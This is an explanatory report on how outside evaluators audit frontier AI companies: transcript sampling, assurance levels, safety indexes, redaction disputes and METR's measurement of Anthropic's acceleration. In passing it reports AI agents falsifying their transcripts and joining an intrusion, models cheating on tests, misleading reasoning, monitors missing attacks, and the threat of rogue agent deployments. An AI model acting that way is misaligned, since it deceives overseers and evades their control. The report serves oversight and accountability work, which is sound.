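To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs a sample of *n* sessions for which 0.99^*n* is no more than 0.05:

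*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Reading a random sample of sessions is a good way to show that a problem is uncommon, but a poor way to show that it has never happened. To have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects one session in 100, an evaluator has to read 299 sessions. The number required is roughly 3 divided by the rate of the problem, so a problem that affects one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 sessions. If only one session in a million is bad, the evaluator has to read 950,000 of them for the same chance of finding it.

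The calculation also assumes that the evaluator recognises every problem in the sessions it reads. If it recognises only half of them, it needs to read 598 sessions instead of 299. An evaluator that uses AI to read the sessions may miss problems. METR reported that the AI search for falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation missed several, including one from the agent that had started the message board.

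The calculation assumes that every session has the same chance of selection, so it fails if the developer picks the sessions. If 100 of 10,000 sessions are bad, the developer could hand over 299 good ones, or all 9,900, and the evaluator would have no chance of seeing a problem. Both auditing standards rule out projecting results from hand-picked items onto everything else. The FRC adds that such items provide no audit evidence about the rest.

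A developer's choice of records can make things look better than they are without any dishonesty. An engineer asked to find typical sessions may leave out the ones that crashed or came from an unusual project. Selection can also make things look worse than they are. OpenAI found the first transcripts for the Hugging Face team by searching for signs of intrusion. Those transcripts were useful for learning how the attack worked, but they couldn't show what share of all the agents had taken part, because the search would tend to miss agents that hadn't.

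A random sample can't include records that are missing from the list it is drawn from. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking for the list before asking for any records, and comparing the number of entries with a count from another system. It can then choose entries itself and ask for those records. If the developer can't produce one, the evaluator should treat the missing record as a possible problem until the developer gives a good explanation.

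The Hugging Face team's first check on whether its transcripts were complete relied on 15 relevant messages, of which the team could match three. OpenAI's larger sample was needed because, with so few messages, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of matches runs from about 4% to 48%.

An evaluator looking for a rare but severe problem should also check where it is most likely to occur, such as among the agents with the most permissions. Auditors do the same when they pick out suspicious items, though their findings apply only to those items.

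Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors may also examine every item when they can automate the work. AI makes this realistic for millions of transcripts. Examining every transcript removes the uncertainty from sampling, but the AI can still make mistakes, so people should check a random sample of the transcripts it cleared as well as those it flagged.

### Depending on good faith

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied heavily on documents and answers from the company. METR also had some evidence that was harder for Anthropic to shape. It had measured the models' abilities in earlier work, and it had permission to ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

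METR's interviews with Anthropic employees could have added more, but METR conducted only one before it published. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. This was better than having management choose the interviewees, though employees with concerns might not volunteer.

METR acknowledged at the time that on many points it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

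A developer could game such a review without forging anything, by answering each question truthfully but narrowly, leaving out an awkward document and suggesting interviews with employees who didn't know about the problem. METR's checklist made this harder, but it works only if an employee who reads the answers notices that one is false or incomplete and is willing to say so.

There's no sign that Anthropic tried any of this, and it had little reason to. The models were already in public use, the report was partly practice for later ones, and both sides thought the risk was low. It's less safe to assume good faith when the risk may be high, because an honest answer could then delay an important release. The public also most needs the review to be right in those cases.

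### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much an evaluator could see and what it had to assume. The costs they give are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the evaluator still assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with chains of thought; some internal information; attestations about training | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
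| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing power; interviews across several teams | The areas it samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous access to relevant internal messages | The monitoring works as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
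| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections of hardware; unannounced visits; several independently selected teams | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Evaluators at the lower two levels can find mistakes and sloppy work, and at AAL-2 they can also catch a company that shows them only its best test results, but they are much less likely to detect sustained deception. At AAL-3 they should detect most concealment, though a very sceptical outsider still wouldn't rely on their conclusions when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is for such cases and is based partly on arms control. One example is checking whether the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

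Assurance levels describe how strong the evidence is, so an evaluator could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

In January 2026 the authors recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the technology of the time.

The agreements from autumn 2026 don't exactly match these levels. METR's access at Anthropic looks mostly like AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3, because Anthropic has pledged to continue it and METR can use internal tools. But METR can't see the models' architecture or legally privileged material, so it lacks the authority to examine anything it likes. Apollo gets detailed training records at OpenAI, which also suggests AAL-2, but it can examine only four claims and needs OpenAI's approval for its interviews.

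A developer can prevent an evaluator from reaching a higher level by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues think the evaluator should draw an unfavourable conclusion if the developer refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors do. They also want a fair way to settle disputes over what counts as a good reason, since developers and evaluators will often disagree.

### Gathering evidence at four companies

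For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR gathered much more of its own evidence than it had in the 2025 review. The project grew out of METR's earlier tests of individual models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. To find out, it asked what the agents could do, whether they might try to start one, and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards.

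The process went roughly like this:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving.
2. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones.
3. It wrote a private report for each company.
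4. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. The companies could comment on the draft, but METR didn't need their approval to publish.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence for each question. To find out what the agents could do, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from other organisations and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also asked the companies how they used agents in their own work.

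To assess whether agents might try to cause harm, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies, and cases in which models had cheated on METR's own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour.

METR relied more on the companies to answer the question about safeguards. The companies described their monitoring and said they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR couldn't easily check that statement from outside the training process, but it measured how well the models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning and ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning can be. These tests don't prove the statement was true, but they make METR's conclusions less dependent on it. METR could also draw on the work of one of its researchers, who had tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside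 the company.

METR also counted "noteworthy absences of evidence", meaning things it might have expected to see but didn't. The strength of this evidence again depends on whether anyone would have noticed the missing thing and told METR. Having four companies helps, because if agents at all four had misbehaved in some way, and each company had a 50% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance of METR hearing nothing would be only about 6%. That assumes each company notices and reports independently, but they may share reasons to keep quiet.

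METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Companies could withdraw without public disclosure until they approved the use of their non-public information. The report therefore covers four companies that stayed, and readers cannot tell whether any others dropped out.

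## Grading companies from public documents and questionnaires

METR's pilot report could cover only companies that agreed to take part. Other graders work from public information, so they can grade a company that has never given an evaluator access, and they don't need its money. But they see only what the company publishes, what journalists and courts uncover, and what the company chooses to write in response to a questionnaire.

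The two main examples are the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, and the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much they disclose.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute publishes its index twice a year. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute chose 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders tested a model before release, and sorted them into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (roughly, plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

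Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and the results of other organisations' safety benchmarks. In April they emailed the companies a questionnaire of 34 mostly multiple-choice questions. They asked companies to leave out anything confidential, because the institute planned to publish every answer.

Five of the nine companies replied in 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight companies took part in the previous edition. xAI answered then but not in 2026.

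Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered. They decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is worth 4.0, a B+ is worth 3.3 and an F is worth 0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. The table also includes the scores for one indicator, the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy.

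| Company | Answered in 2026 | Whistleblowing policy (0–10) | Governance grade | Overall score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | B | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 5.6 | C- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 4.7 | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.0 | F | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | F | 0.65 | F |
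| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences in this table don't mean much. OpenAI needed 2.3 for a C+ and missed it by 0.02. If all seven reviewers graded it in every domain, it would have earned a C+ if about three of them had each raised one grade by one step. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is much too large to be explained by a few changed grades.

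### From a whistleblowing policy to a grade

The whistleblowing indicator shows how the institute turns evidence into a grade. Its staff scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of them from international standards for whistleblowing. The items fall into five groups, and Anthropic averaged about 8.3 on reporting channels, 7 on protection from retaliation, 3 on investigations, 0 on quality checks and 10 on provisions specific to AI. Anthropic's whistleblowing score of 5.7 is the mean of those five averages.

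The reviewers considered this score alongside three other governance indicators: the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, and how it has treated people who raised concerns. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored within 0.3 points of one another on the policy itself, but their governance grades were B, C- and C, respectively.

The reviewers' comments give part of the explanation. They thought OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's treatment of whistleblowers didn't match the companies' policies, and they marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company. This seems sensible, since a policy does little good if staff suffer for using it. But outsiders can't reproduce this last step, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

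### How the institute scores silence

If the institute found no information on an item, it gave the company 0. One item is whether a company promises to acknowledge a whistleblower's report within seven days. OpenAI scored 10 and the other eight companies scored 0. A 0 may mean that a company has made no such promise, or that the promise is in an internal document the institute never saw.

All nine companies score 0 for a policy on how long they keep whistleblowing records. It would be surprising if a company the size of Google had no such rule, so the zeros probably reflect what companies publish more than what they do.

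Scoring undisclosed items as zero is still defensible, because leaving them out of the average would let a company raise its score by publishing only the best parts of its policy. But if the institute also reported how many items it had no information on, readers could tell a 5 based on full information from a 5 with half the items blank.

### What the questionnaire adds

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, and Meta's full policy is internal. Their scores of 5.6 and 4.7 depend heavily on questionnaire answers and would presumably have been much lower without them. Even xAI's 1.0 comes from answers it gave for the previous edition.

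Companies' answers to the questionnaire also included facts about outside testing that would otherwise have been hard to find. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work on its model only after the model was widely used inside the company. Google DeepMind said it makes the final decision on what its model documentation includes about outside testers' findings.

Answering the questionnaire can hurt a company. OpenAI's answer allowed the Future of Life Institute to criticise it for leaving the period of internal use largely unassessed. Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and got an F for risk assessment. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral got the same grade without answering. A company with bad news therefore has little to gain from candour except credit in the information-sharing domain, where one of the ten indicators is whether the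 company answered the questionnaire.

Most of these answers are unsupported statements, and the institute says it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. But it publishes the answers, so employees can challenge them.

### Scoring disclosure itself

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and measures how much companies reveal about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products can build on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), describes the newest edition, from December 2025, which scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI received scores for the first time.

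The Stanford team asks companies for something closer to a full report than a questionnaire. Seven companies submitted one: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company that doesn't take part still gets a score, but the team has to find its disclosures and may miss some.

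Just over half the companies took part in each project, and four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) didn't take part in the latest edition of either. Anthropic answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire but left the Stanford team to prepare its report, so declining to take part doesn't always mean that a company has little to show.

The average score fell to 40, with IBM at the top and xAI and Midjourney at the bottom, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Stanford's own announcement is titled *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The fall is hard to interpret because the team had also made several indicators stricter and added new companies, and either change can lower the average even if no company discloses less.

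The index may have encouraged disclosure in its early years. Eight developers received scores in both October 2023 and May 2024, and all eight improved, by an average of 19 points. The gains ranged from one point for OpenAI to 50 for AI21 Labs. But companies that know the indicators in advance can publish what earns points, which may not be what readers most need.

Both indexes go out of date quickly. The Stanford team scored OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, but by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute was collecting evidence on GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1.

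### Why a score for disclosure isn't a score for safety

People who use a transparency index as a safety ranking could pick the wrong company. Suppose one company reports that its testers found 40 ways to get dangerous instructions out of a model and that it has fixed none of them, while another has fixed every weakness it found and published nothing. The first company deserves the better transparency score, even though the second has the safer model.

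Scores on the AI Safety Index, which is meant to measure safety, also depend partly on how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. The index also left out some important practices, such as spending on securing model weights, because companies rarely publish enough about them.

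Some of the institute's evidence doesn't depend on what companies disclose. Other organisations run the benchmarks, and the reviewers took account of lawsuits over self-harm and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Outsiders can compare old and new versions of a safety framework. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding. An evaluator checking a few agreed claims inside one company might never have examined these changes.

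Public evidence also leaves out problems that haven't come to light yet. Anthropic got the best overall grade in July and disclosed the gap in its bioweapons filters only in August, so the reviewers couldn't take it into account.

A grader can also miss public evidence. One indicator covers whether independent experts have reviewed a company's safety evaluations, and the evidence sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. METR had by then published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. They may have been omitted because they covered earlier models, while the Anthropic entry covers Claude Opus 4.7. But the same sheet includes a trial with an earlier Anthropic model under another indicator. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". METR's reviews may not amount to an audit, but they were relevant to that judgement.

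### SaferAI and shared evidence

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It updated its ratings in July 2026. The ratings cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible for this work.

A rating based on public documents and questionnaires can show that a framework is vague or has no measurable thresholds, but it would take a compliance review to show whether staff follow the framework.

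The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four-part structure for its safety-frameworks domain, and SaferAI supplied the underlying evidence, but the institute's reviewers did their own scoring. If both organizations rate a company's framework poorly, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide, because an error in the shared evidence could affect both ratings.

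### The graders' own interests

Graders who take no money from the companies can still have reasons to be harsh or lenient. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and asks for donations on its website. It says the index should create "reputational pressure" on companies. An organisation that warns about AI might get more attention, and perhaps more donations, from bad grades than from good ones.

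The Future of Life Institute's main safeguard is to leave the grading to outside reviewers, whom it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. According to its summary of the index, they were volunteers. The institute also publishes the evidence sheets and the companies' answers, so readers can check many of the facts. But it chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation. A panel with different views might have graded the same evidence differently, though views on regulation aren't a financial tie, and it would be hard to find seven experts who have none.

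Two of the indicators are a bit awkward. One gives credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Answering a questionnaire is at least a form of transparency, but signing the letter is closer to taking a position on policy.

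Neither indicator can affect the overall grade much. If a reviewer gave all ten information-sharing indicators equal weight, raising one from F to A would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That could put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, but not OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

The Stanford project had a more conventional conflict of interest. In October 2025 Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google, which the project scores. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclosed this on the first page of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and wrote that the team had finalised all the scores before he started, that he had no further involvement, and that another author, Rishi Bommasani, had independently reviewed his contributions. The review is probably the more important safeguard, because people usually talk to a new employer for some time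 before their first day.

### What companies object to

Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied in the same AFP story (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*) that the institute had "reached out many, many times" without getting an answer to its questionnaire.

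In his reply, Tegmark explains why the institute had so little information but doesn't address whether the indicators fit open models. Mistral has a point about some of them. For example, a company can't easily stop people from removing safeguards once they have downloaded the model. But Mistral also signed a 2024 commitment to publish a safety framework and has not done so, which has nothing to do with how it releases its models.

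OpenAI raised a smaller objection in its questionnaire answers. The institute had asked which forms of retaliation against whistleblowers the company's policy explicitly prohibits, and listed options including dismissal and demotion. OpenAI replied that its policy prohibits retaliation in general, which by law already covers these forms. The institute seems to have accepted this, since it gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 on the item.

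There is a similar difficulty with Chinese companies, which publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they work under different laws and government standards. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain and lets them decide how much weight the rules should get. This is fairer than ignoring the rules, but a government standard shows only what a company is supposed to do. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the questionnaire, so the reviewers had little evidence of how either company applies those standards.

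## Redacting and publishing the findings

The Future of Life Institute doesn't need a developer's consent to publish its grades, but an evaluator who has read confidential documents usually has to show the developer a draft first. What happens to the draft depends on the rights the developer kept under their agreement.

### From draft to publication

The evaluator should first write a complete report, including anything the developer might want to redact. METR did this with its autumn study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. It submitted a report of about 100 pages to the company, according to a passage that Zvi quotes, and later published a version without the material Anthropic had redacted. If an evaluator leaves out sensitive points to avoid an argument with the developer, there is no redaction to disclose, and even the developer's own board never reads those points.

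The developer then checks the facts, since an outsider can easily misread an internal chart or confuse two models with similar codenames. The developer should comment in writing so that the evaluator can later show what it changed and why. These comments can extend from facts to wording. For example, OpenAI's feedback led METR to edit the emphasis and tone of its Hugging Face report.

Next, the developer may request redactions, ideally by marking the exact words it wants removed, giving a reason and proposing replacement text. The evaluator can then check that the replacement is true and still gives readers roughly the right impression. The two sides can often compromise, for example by publishing a range instead of an exact figure. If they can't, the evaluator has only the remedies in its agreement. Reuters reported that under the terms Anthropic announced in October, METR can publicly question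 a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

The evaluator then publishes the report, ideally by a date fixed in advance, because a developer may benefit from delaying a report even if it can't change it. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published only a week later, on 5 November. The published report should state what kind of information the developer removed and whether the conclusions depend on it.

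### What the developer may change

Suppose a draft contains this sentence: "The monitor missed 14 of 50 test attacks because it does not read files that agents send each other." What readers eventually see depends on the developer's rights:

- **Correcting facts.** The developer can point to a log showing that the monitor missed 12 attacks. The evaluator checks the log, changes the number and leaves the rest alone.
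- **Removing defined categories of information.** If unfixed security weaknesses are on the agreed list, the developer can also remove the second half of the sentence. Readers still learn that the monitor missed 12 attacks out of 50.
- **Approving the whole report.** The developer can block publication until the sentence reads "The monitor caught most test attacks." This is true, but much less useful.

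Some agreements let the developer remove any non-public information from the evaluator's report. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so the developer could remove the number and explanation behind a finding, leaving only "The monitor has weaknesses." It couldn't make the evaluator write that the monitor works well, but it could remove the evidence that would persuade readers of the evaluator's verdict.

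### The talks of October 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI promised editorial independence in September, but Reuters reported in October that they had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals.

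One of the two people described other measures under discussion. Company employees might observe the evaluators at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer might be barred from working at another at the same time. An observer could protect secrets but would also make it harder for staff to speak frankly. METR later signed with both companies, so any ban on working at two developers at once must be narrower than one covering whole organisations.

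Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

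Neither reply really contradicts the two sources. Anthropic disputed only that the account applied to all of its talks, and confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports. OpenAI's denial was about the full text and didn't cover redactions.

Anthropic's position seems to have changed within days. One of Reuters' sources said the company's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October. According to CNA, Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR could publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions.

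It isn't clear why Anthropic acted. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's chief executive had also publicly promised much the same control of findings a month earlier.

Those terms cover METR's embedded evaluation. METR's study of Anthropic's speed was a separate project that had begun in August, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it.

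### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews on a wide but predefined range of subjects, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. Two Anthropic employees, whom METR believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration, met METR's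 team often and did some of the analysis. This must have saved METR a lot of time, but it also means METR learned to interpret the data partly from the company that produced it.

METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. The Indian Express reported that three of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. They make it more plausible that Anthropic's pace has changed lastingly, because the public models alone could also be explained by one large jump with its Mythos model and no other change in pace.

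METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty about which models to include and how task difficulty is distributed. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and it thought most of the other assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A reader who sees only "1.5 to 2.8" will think the measurement is more precise than it is.

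METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most METR staff on the project held this view, though METR acknowledged disagreement within the team.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's old rate was 1 and its new rate is 2, AI contributes 0.8 and the rate would be 1.2 without it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

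### What the staff polls add

Anthropic employees voted with emoji reactions in the Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. On average, they reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

Still, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a doubling for the company. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report.

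Progress in AI comes from better software and from more training compute, and METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up. If software had been responsible for half of the earlier progress, it would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Cotra thinks software would need to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better software takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, the work required grows with the square of the rate of discovery, so doubling the rate takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times as much.

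Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. This is close to the 12 in the polls, but a casual poll and a very simple model can easily agree by chance. The calculation mainly shows that the poll result isn't absurd.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR used. Readers get summaries of the redacted material instead.

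METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in how efficiently software uses compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions, but that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

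The table shows that METR's view on bottlenecks, for example, depends on hidden evidence, but it can't show how good that evidence was. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted by Brinsa).

Zvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes the case stronger. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

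METR's earlier reports left out far less. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assumptions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of these affected the conclusions. In its spring 2026 report on four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

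A report with no redactions can still omit evidence it relies on. In its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on. But the section METR reviewed relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey results, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

A developer can also change what an evaluator finds by changing the scope of the evaluation. Midway through the autumn study, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR disclosed the change. Otherwise, with no finding to redact, readers would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

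METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a pressure similar to one it had acknowledged in its Hugging Face report.

### Anthropic's defence

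Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. "We redacted a lot", he wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

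The roadmap argument is serious. If a few techniques explain much of the acceleration, rivals could copy them soon after publication. But this is a much stronger reason to keep secret how Anthropic sped up than by how much. METR's public report, for instance, has no acceleration figures for individual stages of model training. A rival could learn something from such figures, such as where to look for improvements, but far less than from a description of the methods.

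The two reasons also support many of the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted, so it had more reason than usual to be careful with commercial information.

To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish two unwelcome conclusions: that the company was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown, and that its August risk report had understated the speed-up. McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own.

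Zvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read METR's full report. They could then question METR's reasoning without giving rivals the roadmap, if they kept the report confidential and had technical staff who could understand it.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

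1. Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's public report and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

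Under the framework, Anthropic can meet the first condition by expecting a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one. The declaration therefore doesn't confirm METR's measurement, though it came five days later and points in the same direction.

Cotra may well be right, but readers can't tell from what Anthropic allowed METR to publish whether a doubling had already happened. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above 2. The comparison periods also differ. The framework uses Anthropic's fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought Anthropic's growth in its early years might have been unusually slow, so double METR's baseline could be less than double the framework's.

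### Reading a redacted report

Readers can get more out of a redacted report by considering how much support each conclusion has apart from the evaluator's reputation. That support varies a lot among the conclusions of METR's study.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The interval, the alternative estimates and the scores of public models | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, which METR did not test itself |
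| Models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | The benchmark estimate and general accounts from staff | METR's reading of the redacted measures |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | METR's statement that it is confident | Anthropic's internal compute figures, and METR's reading of them |
| AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% | Staff polls and a few remarks from interviews | Most of METR's reasons |
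| There is no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months | METR's admission that its view changed several times | The analysis of bottlenecks |

The benchmark conclusion is the one best supported by published evidence. Someone who distrusted METR could still examine the public models' scores and see how much the estimate changes under different assumptions. That evidence alone makes some acceleration look likely, but a doubling is only one of several reasonable estimates.

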